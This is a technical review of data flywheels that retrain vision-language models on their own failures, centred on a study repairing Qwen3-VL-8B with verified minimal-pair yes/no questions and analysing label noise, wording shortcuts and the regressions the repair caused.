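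These labels become search queries for web pages, public datasets and the company's own documents. The first round collects about 2,000 documents per label, and later rounds shift toward labels where the model still makes errors. Specialized models transcribe the text, tables and formulas, while a separate program generates pages with layouts that are hard to find. The benchmark pages never enter the training data. MLLM-DataEngine separates its training data from its benchmark less strictly, because it gives GPT-4 the failed test questions when generating new ones.

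Huang and colleagues report five rounds for their smaller model. Round 1 used public and hand-labeled data. The next four added, in order, web documents, generated pages, data on single elements such as charts and formulas, and general questions about images. They present the last two rounds as expanding the model's capabilities, but the scores of the original model, Qwen3.5-2B, which they list in a separate table, suggest a different reading. A dash marks a score they do not report.

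| Test | Original model | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Parsing pages (olmOCR-Bench) | 77.2 | 28.4 | 83.3 | 85.3 | 84.7 | 84.3 |
| Page layout (DocLayNet) | 23.1 | 49.0 | 62.5 | 62.3 | 61.7 | 60.8 |
| Formulas | 95.7 | – | – | no valid output | 96.7 | 96.8 |
| Charts to tables | 78.7 | – | – | 17.4 | 79.7 | 80.0 |
| Chemical formulas | 41.5 | – | – | no valid output | 63.5 | 64.3 |
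| Infographic questions (InfoVQA) | 72.4 | – | – | 21.7 | 53.0 | 75.7 |
| General skills (MMBench) | 71.3 | – | – | 62.1 | 69.1 | 77.7 |

The original model could read formulas and charts and answer questions about infographics. It had lost these skills by Round 3, after training on whole-page parsing and layout, and the last two rounds mostly restored them. The chart score, for example, more than quadrupled in Round 4 but ended only one point above where it had started. Chemical formula recognition is an exception, improving by almost 23 points over the original model.

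The same applies to the 54.9-point jump in Round 2, which Huang and colleagues attribute to large-scale mining of documents that match the model's weaknesses. Most of that jump reversed a collapse in Round 1, and the model ended 6.1 points above the original. They did not train a comparison model on an equal number of random web documents, so it is unclear how much of that 6.1-point gain required the taxonomy.

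Over the last two rounds, scores fell by one point on page parsing and 1.5 on layout. Huang and colleagues give error margins of about one point for their page-parsing scores, so the page-parsing drop may be noise. They do not report how often each label occurred in each round, which would show whether particular failures returned or new ones appeared.

### When to stop

Huang and colleagues stop when further rounds bring negligible gains on their benchmarks. Using the same benchmarks throughout makes the rounds comparable, but the stopping rule cannot detect failures that no benchmark covers, or gains and losses that cancel out within a benchmark.

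Infinity-Parser2 shows that such a rule can miss losses on tasks outside the guiding benchmarks, which in this case cover page parsing, layout and single elements. After all training, including a later stage of reinforcement learning, the smaller model's score fell from 70.4 to 59.5 on MathVista, a test of mathematical reasoning about pictures, and from 64.0 to 57.1 on MMStar. The larger model lost 4.7 and 3.4 points on the same tests. The training data included general image questions as replay, but these did not prevent the losses.

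A model's score on one benchmark can also level off while its score on another is still improving. MiniGPT4-v2 gained 12.6 points on SEED-Bench in its first round, 2.0 in its second and only 0.03 in its third. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the model was reaching limits such as image resolution. But its VizWiz score rose by 0.8 points in the third round, more than in the first two rounds combined.

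A repair can be judged more reliably on data that weren't used to find the failures. *Xiaomi-OCR-0 Technical Report* (2026) splits a text-reading system's difficult documents into two parts before anyone analyzes the errors. One part guides what new data to generate, and the other stays fixed for validation. An automated agent accepts a batch of new data only after checking results on the validation set and running a separate test for regressions. By contrast, *A Failure-Driven Data Flywheel for Post-Training Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) uses one development set both to choose the best version of a model and to decide which situations, such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind an obstacle, need more data.

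A fresh validation set still tests only the kinds of failure that someone has thought to include. Hashmi and colleagues address this in their search for VisionPsy-Nano's failures by reserving part of the search for exploration. The system draws an image from source $s$ with probability

$$p_s \propto \frac{\epsilon}{|S|} + (1-\epsilon)\,\hat r_s, \qquad \epsilon = 0.35,$$

where $|S|$ is the number of sources and $\hat r_s$ is the failure rate found so far in source $s$. Even a source with no known failures therefore keeps receiving some attention. Over successive rounds, the search revised every weakness on its starting list and found others in categories the list had left out, including unwarranted refusals and nonsensical arithmetic. A stopping rule based on the starting list would have missed them.

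## Training Qwen3-VL on its own failures: the data and the repair

Qi and Wang trained Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, an open VLM from Alibaba with almost nine billion parameters, directly on its own failures. They did not use a stronger model to write new questions from those failures. They tested the repaired model without the picture, with reworded questions, and on unconditioned items, and compared it with copies trained on other data.

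### Pairs of questions with opposite answers

Every training and test item is a minimal pair: one image with two yes/no questions that differ in a single detail and have opposite answers. Qwen has to answer both correctly to get the pair right. A model that always answers yes gets no pairs right, and one that guesses at random gets a quarter of them on average.

A program writes five types of questions from the annotations of two photograph collections, COCO and GQA. The last column gives the share of pairs that Qwen failed when Qi and Wang tested it on 500,000 pairs of each type.

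| Question type | Example of the two questions | Pairs failed |
|---|---|---:|
| Object existence | Is there a lamp? Is there a picture? | 14.2% |
| Attribute | Is there a white drape? A purple one? | 25.9% |
| Spatial relation | Is a car above a skateboard? Below it? | 53.7% |
| Counting | Is there exactly one toilet? Are there six? | 6.7% |
| Negation | Is there a toaster left of a knife? Is there no toaster there? | 10.7% |

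Spatial relations refer to positions in the picture, so a car in the background can count as above a skateboard in the foreground. Negation pairs can involve objects that are present or absent.

Qi and Wang score an answer by comparing the probabilities that Qwen gives to "Yes" and "No" as the first word. A pair counts as a failure if either answer disagrees with the stored label. The failure rate was 25.3% in a first search of 69,000 pairs and 22.2% in the larger search.

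### Why mined failures have so many wrong labels

One of the researchers examined 100 failures from the search, 20 of each type, and found that only 45 were clear errors by Qwen. Another 18 were ambiguous, and 37 had a wrong stored label. In one pair, the label described a sandwich on a plate that held chicken. Wrong labels were most common for attributes (10 of 20 failures) and least common for counting and negation (5 of 20 each).

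Some of these mistakes come from the annotations. When Neuhaus and Hein rechecked COCO pictures, they found that the original annotators had missed people behind glass and labeled a scooter as a motorcycle. Searching for failures concentrates such mistakes, because a correct answer counts as a failure when the label is wrong. Suppose that 10 of 100 pairs have a wrong label and that a model is right about 90% of pictures. It fails 9 of the 90 correctly labeled pairs. It is also right about 9 of the 10 mislabeled pairs, which count as failures too, so half of its 18 failures are mislabeled. For a model that is right about 99% of pictures, the share exceeds 90%, so the problem gets worse as models improve.

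Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, expresses the effect as

$$\theta = \frac{\pi c}{f}.$$

Here $\pi$ is the share of all items that are wrongly labeled, $f$ is the share of all items that count as failures, and $c$ is the share of wrongly labeled items that count as failures. The result $\theta$ is the share of failures that are wrongly labeled. It exceeds $\pi$ whenever wrongly labeled items fail more often than the average item.

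Guo tested this on ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, which other researchers had relabeled by hand. The original label was wrong for 11.1% of all images, but for 28% of those that one ResNet-50 misclassified. The ResNet-50 got about a quarter of the images wrong, so the formula implies that it misclassified about 63% of the wrongly labeled images and 20% of the others. Among the images that all 66 classifiers in the main comparison got wrong, 61% had a wrong label. *When does dough become a bagel?* (Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues, 2022) had already reviewed the remaining ImageNet mistakes of a few top models and found that nearly half were not mistakes.

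Qi and Wang's labels show the same pattern. In a random sample of 920 pairs that the researcher could answer, the stored labels disagreed with the researcher's answers on 16.6%. In the audit of failures, 37 of the 82 unambiguous pairs (45%) had wrong labels.

### Three models check the labels

Training on a mislabeled pair teaches Qwen to contradict the picture. To remove such pairs, Qi and Wang had Claude Sonnet 5, Seed2.1 Pro and Gemini 3.6 Flash answer the questions. Each model received the picture and one question at a time, without the stored label or Qwen's answer, and replied yes, no or uncertain. Qi and Wang kept a pair only if at least two of the three models agreed with the stored label on both questions.

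The researchers kept 33.1% of the 45,430 failures they checked. They rejected 57.8% because a majority of the judges contradicted a label and 9.0% because there was no clear answer. In a separate check of pairs drawn whether or not Qwen had failed them, the judges accepted 88.7% of the pairs Qwen got right but only 45.6% of those it failed.

On the 100 audited failures, the judges rejected 36 of the 37 wrong labels. They also rejected 15 of Qwen's 45 real errors, 12 of them because a majority contradicted a correct label, apparently making the same mistake as Qwen. Qi and Wang had used the same 100 pairs to adjust the procedure, so the procedure may do worse on other pairs.

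Three judges from different companies may still make the same errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested three leading models, each from a different company, on choosing the better of two text answers. Each was right more than 90% of the time, but all three made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. The task and most of the models differed from those here, so this figure may not apply to questions about pictures.

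The filter therefore tends to keep failures that stronger models do not share. The held-out failures passed through the same filter, so the repair rate is weak evidence of how well the training repairs errors that Qwen shares with the judges, which may be harder to repair.

Some false statements also remained in the training data. The researcher checked 200 of the answers written for training and judged 176 correct, 10 false, and 14 uncertain or ambiguous. Five of the false answers were among the 40 about counting.

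Qwen's own confidence could not replace the judges. It scored 0.76 at telling wrong labels from the other audited failures, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Hashmi and colleagues also keep only failures with reliable reference answers when they search VisionPsy-Nano's training data.

### The answers, the loss and the replay

Qi and Wang took 3,000 verified failures of each type. They used 12,000 pairs for training and held out two sets of 1,500, with no image in more than one set. They used the first held-out set while developing the method and saved the second for a final check.

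Each training answer starts with yes or no and then states the fact, as in "No, there is one truck, not six." A program fills in these sentences from the annotations. Because the yes/no decision is only one token in a sentence of about eleven, most of the training would normally go into the explanation. Qi and Wang therefore give the decision extra weight. For an answer of $L$ tokens, with loss $\ell_t$ on token $t$, the loss for one question is

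$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{question}} = \frac{w\,\ell_1 + \sum_{t=2}^{L}\ell_t}{w+L-1}.$$

The loss for a pair is the average over its two questions. With $w=1$, every token counts equally, so at the average length of 10.87 tokens the decision has 9.2% of the weight. Qi and Wang use $w=2$, which raises its share to 16.9%.

They use LoRA to train only the part of the model that processes language, and leave the part that turns pictures into features fixed. Any improvement must therefore come from using the existing visual features better or from learning patterns in the questions.

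Half of the loss comes from replay. The 12,000 replay examples include picture descriptions, questions about photographs and charts, and instructions without pictures. For 8,020 of them, the target is the original Qwen's answer, so training on them encourages the model to keep answering as before. The rest use answers from existing datasets. The whole run takes about four hours on one GPU.

Other versions of the recipe show why Qi and Wang included the explanations and the replay. Training on bare yes/no answers gave a slightly higher repair rate, 84.0%, and slightly higher accuracy on the unconditioned test. But on POPE with Neuhaus and Hein's corrected labels, this version answered yes to 51.7% of questions, up from 44.1% for the original Qwen, and the share of yes answers that were correct fell from 92.4% to 81.3%.

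Leaving out replay had a larger effect of the same kind. The repair rate was 84.1%, but the model answered yes to 65.2% of the POPE questions, and only 66.6% of those answers were right. It also lost 13.8 points on NaturalBench, a set of difficult paired questions about photographs. These losses did not show up in the repair rate or the unconditioned test. Each of these alternatives was trained only once.

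Qi and Wang preregistered rules for choosing among recipes. One rule, which relied on the repair rate, selected the bare yes/no answers. But they chose the weight and the amount of replay by judgment, and the final recipe is not the winner under any single rule.

### What the repair rate measures

The repaired Qwen gets 82.8% of the first held-out set right, averaged over five training runs that ranged from 82.1% to 83.5%. The rate is 82.9% on the set saved for the final check. The original Qwen gets 10.0% of the first set right, although all of these pairs were failures when Qi and Wang found them.

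The errors most likely disappeared because of a small change in the instructions, which in the test ask for an answer based only on what is visible. The original Qwen had only narrowly favored many of the wrong answers, typically by about 62% to 38% on the questions where the answer changed. With the instructions from the search, the original Qwen fails every pair, and one repaired copy gets 81.2% right.

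Much of this success is possible without looking at the picture. Qi and Wang trained simple classifiers on only the text of the training questions, and these got 73.2% of the held-out pairs right. The wording of the verified failures therefore contains patterns that predict the answers.

The negation pairs show how this happens. Of the 300 held-out pairs, 281 concern objects that are present and only 19 concern absent ones. A rule that always assumes the object is present, and so answers "no" whenever a question denies it, would get 281 of 300 right, or 93.7%, which is exactly what the question-only classifiers score. On unconditioned negation pairs, where half the objects are absent, the classifiers score 50%.

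The counting questions contain a different cue, because the generator uses the singular only when it asks about one object. Answering yes to singular questions and no to plural ones gets 78.7% of the held-out counting pairs right, and 91.3% of the unconditioned ones. Verifying the labels does not remove this shortcut, because it comes from how the generator words the questions.

The classifiers show what a model could learn from the wording. To see how much the repaired Qwen had learned from it, Qi and Wang replaced every picture with a black image of the same size.

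| Question type | Pairs right with the picture | Pairs right with a black image |
|---|---:|---:|
| Spatial relation | 93.0% | 28.8% |
| Counting | 90.0% | 76.6% |
| Negation | 88.9% | 63.7% |
| Object existence | 76.3% | 30.3% |
| Attribute | 66.1% | 38.3% |
| All | 82.8% | 47.5% |

The original Qwen gets 1.9% right with a black image, probably because it usually says no to both questions. The repaired model gets 47.5%, almost twice the 25% expected from coin flips. One repaired copy did about as well with an unrelated photograph (46.2%) as with a black image (48.3%), so the high score probably isn't due to a black image being unusual input.

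The real repair may be larger than the remaining 35.3 points, because the repaired Qwen may use the picture even on questions it could answer from the wording alone. On counting, however, it loses only 13.4 points without the picture, so the repair rate there is weak evidence of better vision. The drop of 64.2 points on spatial relations is much stronger evidence that it uses the picture for those questions.

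Other template-based questions have the same weakness. Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, examined a video model trained on 10,000 questions made with the templates of VSI-Bench, a test of spatial understanding. After training, its score rose by 20.4 points when tested with the video and by 18.8 points when tested without it. A model can learn answer patterns from new training questions without seeing the test. For example, over half of the benchmark's counting questions have the answer "2".

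Qi and Wang also reworded the held-out questions while keeping the pictures and labels. The repair rate fell from 82.8% to 75.4% overall, and from 92.9% to 76.8% on spatial relations, so part of the repair is specific to the original phrasing. The original Qwen's rate rose from 10.0% to 25.1%, because these pairs were selected for its errors on the old wording. The repaired model's lead therefore shrank from 72.8 to 50.3 points.

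Even the reworded test does not remove every cue. For counting, the program used new false numbers and removed the contrast between singular and plural, but answering yes only when the number is one still gets 78.7% of the pairs right. The copy trained on bare yes/no answers lost only 1.8 points when the questions changed, so the longer answers may have made the repair depend more on the original phrasing.

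### The unconditioned test

For the unconditioned test, Qi and Wang drew pairs from everything the program had generated, whether or not Qwen had failed them, and excluded any pictures used elsewhere. One of the researchers answered each question from the picture, without seeing the stored label or any model's answer. Removing unclear pairs and pairs with the same answer to both questions left 747 pairs, about 150 of each type.

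The original Qwen gets 87.4% of these pairs right. Its 12.6% failure rate is much lower than the 22.2% in the search, partly because fewer labels are wrong. The repaired Qwen gets 92.4% right, a gain of 5.0 points (95% interval, 2.5 to 7.5).

This gain is the net effect of corrections and new errors. The repair fixes about 69 pairs, or 73.8% of the original errors, which adds 9.3 points (73.8% of 12.6). It breaks about 32 pairs, or 4.9% of those that were right before, which subtracts 4.3 points (4.9% of 87.4). The new errors cancel almost half of the benefit. A copy trained on the replay examples alone also broke 3.5% of the right pairs, so some of the new errors occur even without repair data.

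All of the net gain comes from spatial relations, where accuracy rises from 66.7% to 96.8%, or about 45 more correct pairs out of 150. The other four types together have about eight fewer correct pairs, mainly on negation.

The question-only classifiers get 68.0% of the unconditioned spatial pairs right, perhaps because many objects have typical positions. But on the spatial pairs the classifiers get wrong, the repair raises Qwen's accuracy from 70.8% to 97.5%. Learning which arrangements are common would have lowered accuracy on these pairs, so the repaired model must be using the picture.

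Most of the improvement is in telling above from below. The original Qwen gets 91.8% of the left/right pairs right but only 42.9% of the above/below pairs, and the repair raises these figures to 98.1% and 95.6%. Part of this gain may come from learning how the program defines "above" rather than from better perception. The program labels a distant car as above a skateboard because the car appears higher in the picture, whereas a person might say the car is behind the skateboard.

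The test also favors clear cases. The researcher had to label 372 spatial pairs to obtain the 150, because in 153 pairs at least one question had no clear answer, and in 68 both questions had the same answer. The labels seem consistent, since the researcher gave the same answer to 194 of 200 repeated questions, but no second person checked them.

### Whether the failures mattered

To find out which part of the data produced the gain, Qi and Wang trained other copies of Qwen with the same settings and the same replay examples. The table gives the share of pairs each copy got right. The last column gives the share of the original Qwen's correct answers on the unconditioned test that became wrong after training. The results for replay alone and for verified random pairs come from one training run each.

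| Training data | Held-out failures | Held-out failures, black image | Unconditioned test | Right pairs broken |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None (original Qwen) | 10.0% | 1.9% | 87.4% | – |
| Replay only | 9.9% | 1.5% | 85.3% | 3.5% |
| VisMin, own format | 17.5% | 1.7% | 86.9% | 2.6% |
| VisMin, yes/no format | 27.0% | 8.7% | 84.5% | 6.2% |
| Unverified failures | 76.0% | 48.8% | 80.8% | 17.6% |
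| Verified random pairs | 73.4% | 32.7% | 92.0% | 4.3% |
| Verified failures | 82.8% | 47.5% | 92.4% | 4.9% |

Replay alone repairs nothing, so additional training is not enough to explain the result.

Awal, Ahmadi and colleagues (2024) built the *VisMin* dataset by using language models and image generators to change one object, attribute, count or spatial relation at a time. This produced 64,392 training examples, which were not aimed at any particular model's failures. In their own experiments, training on these examples improved CLIP and the VLM Idefics2 on a range of tests of fine detail.

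Qi and Wang trained one copy of Qwen on VisMin's original tasks, in which the model matches captions with images. This repaired 17.5% of the held-out failures. Converting the examples to yes/no questions raised the figure to 27.0%, with the best results on counting (53.8%) and spatial relations (35.4%). Neither version improved accuracy on the unconditioned test.

This comparison shows that practice with small visual changes does not by itself repair Qwen's failures. It does not show that the training data had to include those failures, because VisMin also has different pictures and wording, contains no negation, and never went through the three judges. Its training examples were checked only automatically. When Awal and colleagues had people review pictures from the same process for their benchmark, only 26% passed the first check, and the rest failed mostly because they looked unnatural.

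The verified random pairs are a much closer control than AdaVision's generic data, which used ordinary pictures of each class and not further examples of unusual scenes. The random pairs come from the same program and passed the same judges, but Qi and Wang drew them regardless of whether Qwen had failed.

Training on the random pairs repaired 73.4% of the held-out failures, 9.4 points fewer than training on the verified failures did in the matching run. On the unconditioned test, the random pairs reached 92.0% and the verified failures 92.8%, a difference small enough to be chance. The random pairs also raised accuracy on spatial relations to 96.0%, almost the same as the verified failures. Using verified failures instead of random pairs therefore made little difference on tests that did not consist of failures.

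Tests with a black image in place of the picture help explain the higher repair rate. In the matching run, the model trained on failures got 48.3% of the held-out pairs right without the picture, compared with 32.7% for the model trained on random pairs. This 15.6-point lead was larger than its 9.4-point lead with the picture. Much of the gain from training on failures therefore seems to come from learning how the failures are worded.

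The control does not show that failures are useless for training, since 22.9% of the random pairs, or about 2,700, were failures too. But it suggests that skipping the search for failures would save work. The judges accepted 72.5% of the random pairs and only a third of the failures, so collecting 12,000 verified pairs at random takes less than half as many checks.

### Training on unverified failures

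Skipping the judges did far more harm. The copy trained on 12,000 unverified failures repaired 76.0% of the held-out failures, 6.8 points fewer than the copy trained on verified failures. The comparison favors the latter because the judges had approved every test pair. From this figure alone, the benefit of verification might seem modest.

On the unconditioned test, the unverified model got 80.8% right, 6.6 points below the original Qwen. It learned spatial relations, gaining about 44 pairs, but lost about 76 pairs on negation, where its accuracy fell from 88.7% to 37.8%.

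Most of these errors concern absent objects. The unverified model usually wrongly answers no when asked whether there is no toaster in a picture without one. It gets 3 of 75 such pairs right (4.0%), compared with 88.0% for the original Qwen and 6.7% for the question-only classifiers. Like the classifiers, the model seems to have learned to answer negated questions as if the object were always there.

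The test with black images supports this. On held-out negation failures, the unverified model did six points better on average with a black image than with the real picture, while the verified model did 25.2 points worse. The verified model therefore still uses the picture, though it has a milder form of the same problem with absent objects.

Wrong labels probably encourage this shortcut. When a label contradicts the picture, using the picture leads to an answer that doesn't match the label, while the wording may still predict it. Alavi found something similar when a few edited photographs showed the wrong bird and the classifier came to rely more on the watermark. But wrong labels may not fully explain the shortcut here, because the audit found fewer of them for negation than for attributes or spatial relations, and filtering by the judges also changes which kinds of pairs remain.

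The benchmarks that Qi and Wang used during development did not reveal the shortcut. The unverified model scored within 0.7 points of the verified one on all four of the benchmarks for which they report both models' scores, including POPE with corrected labels. These benchmarks probably contain too few questions like "Is there no toaster?" to expose the error.

All of these results come from one VLM, and two of its traits may have shaped them. Qwen started with an unusually clear weakness in telling above from below, and about 2,400 spatial training pairs were enough to correct it, whether or not Qwen had failed those pairs. It was also accurate enough on the other question types that few real errors were left to repair. A weaker VLM would make more real errors, so wrong labels would make up a smaller share of its failures, and selecting failures for training might help it more. Qi and Wang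 leave testing a second model to future work. They also did not test questions that people write in their own words, which would lack the templates' regularities.

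## What the Qwen3-VL repair broke

The repaired Qwen scores five points higher than the original on the unconditioned pairs, but it fails about 32 pairs that the original answered correctly. The largest loss on that test is in negation. Qi and Wang also found losses on tasks their training pairs did not cover, such as comparing two images. Most of these losses depend on the repair data, but one appears even when Qwen trains only on the replay examples.

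### Negations about absent objects

The repaired Qwen gets 88.9% of the held-out negation failures right, but its accuracy on unconditioned negation pairs fell from 88.7% to 79.7%. The whole loss comes from absent objects, for which accuracy fell from 88.0% to 65.9%, a loss of about 17 of 75 pairs. Accuracy for present objects rose from 89.3% to 93.6%, a gain of about three of 75 pairs.

Only 146 of the 2,400 negation pairs used for training (6.1%) concern absent objects. The training pairs, like the held-out failures, therefore reward a model for assuming that every object is present.

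To see whether Qwen had learned this assumption, Qi and Wang compared its answers with and without the picture. Let $y$ be the correct answer to question $q$ about image $I$, let $\bar y$ be the wrong answer, and let $B$ be a black image. The log-odds of the correct answer split into two parts:

$$\log\frac{P(y\mid I,q)}{P(\bar y\mid I,q)} = \underbrace{\log\frac{P(y\mid B,q)}{P(\bar y\mid B,q)}}_{\text{wording}} + \underbrace{v(I,q)}_{\text{image}}.$$

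The wording part is Qwen's preference when given only a black image. The image part $v$ is what the real picture adds. Qwen answers correctly when the sum of the two parts is positive.

On negations about absent objects, training lowered the wording part by 10.3 and raised the image part by 3.9. Qwen therefore uses the picture more than before, but not enough to offset its new bias toward answering as if the object were there. The net change of −6.4 divides the odds of the correct answer by about 600. Many answers stay correct because the original Qwen gave them very high odds. The split between wording and image is approximate, since a black image is unusual input and may itself affect the answer.

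The copy trained on verified random pairs gives more direct evidence that the missing examples matter. About 23% of its training negations concern whether an absent object exists, compared with 1.9% for the copy trained on failures. It kept the original accuracy on these questions, getting 24 of 25 pairs right, while the copy trained on failures got 18 right in the matching run. But the random training pairs included only eight negations about the position of an absent object, such as whether there is no toaster to the left of a knife. On those questions, the copy trained on random pairs went from 18 of 25 pairs right to 4. The groups are small, but accuracy fell on the type of question with few training examples. CLIP had a similar problem when it was trained on hard negatives without correct rewordings and learned to reject both.

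The repair pairs may not have caused the whole loss. A copy trained only on the replay examples also got worse on absent objects, falling from 88.0% to 78.7%, a drop of seven pairs. Qi and Wang trained that copy only once.

NegVQA, an existing negation benchmark, would have given the opposite impression, because accuracy on its negated questions rose from 62.3% to 69.6% after the repair. The copy trained on unverified failures reached 69.3%, although it correctly answered only 4% of the unconditioned negations about absent objects. Qi and Wang attribute about 72% of the repaired model's gain to the model committing to an answer more often, which does not require a better understanding of negation.

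### Learning from the wording despite a filter

The original Qwen could answer almost none of the held-out failures without the picture, but training still taught it to answer from their wording. In *Suppressing the Shortcut Hidden Behind the Gains of VideoLLM Fine-Tuning*, Shin, Kim and Kim (2026) found the same effect with video. They built multiple-choice questions about actions, removed every question that the original model answered correctly three times in a row without the video, and fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B on the rest. Its accuracy rose from 49.1% to 89.6% with the video, but also from 19.3% to 49.8% without it.

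The filter removes questions that the original model can answer from the wording alone, but it cannot remove patterns that the model has yet to learn. Each of the seven models in the study, including Qwen3-VL-8B, gained at least 20 points without the video.

On Perception Test, which has different videos and freely written answer options, Qwen2.5-VL's accuracy stayed at 61.1% with the video but rose from 21.3% to 38.3% without it. As with Qwen's negations, a gain on questions like those in the training data had hidden a greater reliance on text.

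Shin and colleagues reduce this reliance by restricting the LoRA update. They run the original model on questions without videos and record the main directions, $U$, that its internal activations occupy. After every training step, they remove those directions from the LoRA matrix that reads the input:

$$A \leftarrow A\,(I - UU^\top).$$

Here $I$ is the identity matrix. Along the removed directions, the fine-tuned weights respond exactly as the original weights did. The model reached 89.2% accuracy on the training task, almost the same as before. Its gain without the video shrank from 30.5 points to 6.0, and its accuracy on Perception Test rose to 64.3%.

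Nobody has tried this on the Qwen repair. It might reduce the model's reliance on the wording shortcut, but it also blocks useful learning along the same directions. A repair for negation may need some of that learning, because the model has to interpret the word "no" correctly.

### Choosing between two images

Each repair pair concerns a single image. To test a task outside the training data, Qi and Wang used 622 groups from VisMin. Each group has two images that differ in one spatial relation and two captions, one for each image. Qwen receives both images with one caption at a time and must pick the image that matches. A group counts as correct only if Qwen picks the right image for both captions.

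The original Qwen usually described both images before choosing, with a median answer length of 131 tokens. The repaired Qwen usually answered just "First" or "Second". Its accuracy fell from 74.3% to 49.6%, averaged over five training runs, with each run losing 20.9 to 27.2 points.

| Model | Both captions right | Different images chosen for the two captions | Median answer length, tokens |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
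| Original Qwen | 74.3% | 77.2% | 131 |
| Original, told to describe first | 72.5% | 74.4% | 189 |
| Repaired, average of five runs | 49.6% | 51.4% | 2 |
| Repaired, first run | 47.1% | 48.6% | 2 |
| First run, told to describe first | 62.5% | 64.6% | 165 |
| Trained on replay only | 48.4% | 50.0% | 2 |
| Repaired without replay | 41.5% | 42.9% | 69 |
| Repaired with two-image replay, first run | 76.0% | 78.1% | 126 |
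| Repaired with two-image replay, other four runs | 55.9–60.8% | 58.2–63.2% | 2–3 |

The repaired Qwen's new errors come almost entirely from picking the same image for both captions. In the first run, it did this in 206 of the 209 groups that the original model got right and the repaired model got wrong. When the model picks different images for the two captions, it is right 96% to 97% of the time, both before and after the repair.

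Scoring both captions together makes the loss easier to see, because a model that picks the same image for both captions is always right about exactly one. If each caption counted separately, the first run's accuracy would have fallen from about 86% to 73%, roughly half the drop in the group score.

When Qi and Wang swapped the order of the images, the repaired model chose the same image in 818 of 1,241 cases and the same position in 423, so it doesn't simply favor one position. But it chose the first image in 60.5% of answers, compared with 51.4% for the original model.

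Training on the replay examples alone lowered accuracy to 48.4%, so the drop can occur without the repair data. The form of these examples is a likely cause. None of them involves choosing between two images, and about a third use answers from existing datasets, which include many yes/no answers. They may have taught Qwen to answer other closed questions briefly.

Telling the repaired Qwen to describe each image before answering recovered 15.4 points and 123 of the 209 lost groups in the first run. Over five runs, the gain ranged from 6.1 to 15.4 points and averaged 10.7, less than half of the average loss. The instruction restores a step that training had removed. It isn't a better prompt in general, since it slightly lowered the original model's accuracy.

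Short answers are not the whole explanation. The copy trained without replay still wrote a median of 69 tokens but did worst of all.

Qi and Wang also tried to prevent the loss by replacing 1,500 of the image descriptions in the replay data with two-image choices. They used ordinary COCO photographs and the original Qwen's answers, keeping only the cases where it had matched both captions correctly. In the first run, accuracy recovered completely, to 76.0%, and the model again described the images before choosing.

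The other four runs showed smaller gains. The five gains over the ordinary repair were 28.9, 9.8, 8.5, 12.1 and 2.6 points, averaging 12.4 (95% interval 0.1 to 24.7). Without the first run, the average is about eight points. Two-image replay did not change the average repair rate and lowered accuracy on unconditioned pairs by only 0.4 points, so it seems worth including, though the first run alone would have greatly overstated its benefit.

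### Objects under other objects

The unconditioned pairs come from the same program as the training pairs, so Qi and Wang also tested spatial relations on What'sUp, a separate set of controlled photographs. It has 205 pairs of objects, each photographed in four arrangements, such as a scarf on, under, to the left of, and to the right of a table. For each photograph, they wrote one yes/no question about the true relation and one about its opposite. They counted a photograph as correct only if a model answered both questions correctly.

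Accuracy over all 820 photographs fell from 95.6% to 89.4%. The loss comes from the 103 photographs of one object under another, where accuracy fell from 84.5% to 26.4%. The repaired Qwen almost always says correctly that the first object is under the second, but for 70.3% of these photographs it also says that the first object is on the second.

The table shows how often each model answers yes to the two questions about the "under" photographs, and how often it gets both right. The last column gives the result when the model instead chooses among four captions.

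| Model | Yes to "under" (true) | Yes to "on" (false) | Both right | Right caption chosen |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Original Qwen | 96.1% | 11.7% | 84.5% | 100% |
| Trained on replay only | 96.1% | 7.8% | 88.3% | 99.8% |
| Trained on verified random pairs | 98.1% | 50.5% | 45.6% | 100% |
| Trained on unverified failures | 100% | 97.7% | 2.3% | 100% |
| Repaired Qwen | 99.8% | 70.3% | 26.4% | 100% |

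Unlike the two-image loss, this loss did not appear after training on replay alone, so it depends on the program's question pairs. The random pairs caused it too, but selecting failures made it worse.

The repaired Qwen can still tell the arrangements apart. It picked the right caption for every "under" photograph, and its caption-choice accuracy over the whole set was 97.7%, compared with 97.6% for the original. On the "under" photographs, its log-odds of "yes" over "no" average +7.7 for the true question and +1.3 for the false one. The original Qwen averaged −7.5 for the false question. The repaired model still picks the right caption because the true relation scores higher than the false one. But to answer the yes/no questions correctly, it also needs the false relation to score below zero, which on average no longer happens.

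A general tendency to answer yes does not fully explain the error. With a black image, the repaired Qwen answered yes to about a third of the "on" questions, while the original answered yes to none. But the copy trained on random pairs answered no to every question about a black image and still wrongly answered "on" for half of the "under" photographs.

The choice of words also matters. None of the 24,000 training questions contains the word "under", although thousands contain "above" or "below". When Qi and Wang replaced "under" and "on" with "below" and "above", the repaired Qwen got 99.6% of the "under" photographs right. But for photographs of one object on top of another, it agreed that the first was above the second only 46.0% of the time, compared with 99.0% for the original Qwen.

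The training pairs about positions seemed the most likely cause, so Qi and Wang trained another copy without any left/right or above/below questions. It made the same error on 79.6% of the "under" photographs and the reverse error, answering "under", on 86.4% of the "on" photographs. Training on the other question types was thus enough to make Qwen accept false relations. The experiment does not show what the position questions contributed, because this copy was also trained on some pairs more than once and Qi and Wang did only one training run.

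### Lost ability and changed answering

The caption results suggest that the repair changed how Qwen answers one kind of question but left its ability to recognize the relation intact. *SEFE* (Chen, Cong and colleagues, 2025) makes a related distinction between superficial and essential forgetting. Forgetting is superficial when a model's answers no longer have the expected form, for example when it gives a word instead of an option letter. It is essential when the form is right but the content is wrong, which the paper treats as a true loss of knowledge.

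Qwen's answers about objects under other objects do not fit this scheme. "Yes" is a valid but wrong answer, which would count as essential forgetting. But the model still has the knowledge, because it picks the right caption for the same photograph. A tester therefore needs to check an ability in more than one question format to establish that it is lost.

*SEFE* trained LLaVA-1.5 on eight tasks in sequence, after which its average accuracy was 41.6%. Rewriting 20% of each task's data into other answer formats raised this to 47.9%. Accuracy rose to 58.6% when training also discouraged changes to the weights that earlier tasks had altered most. Varying the answer format therefore helped, but much of the loss needed a different fix.

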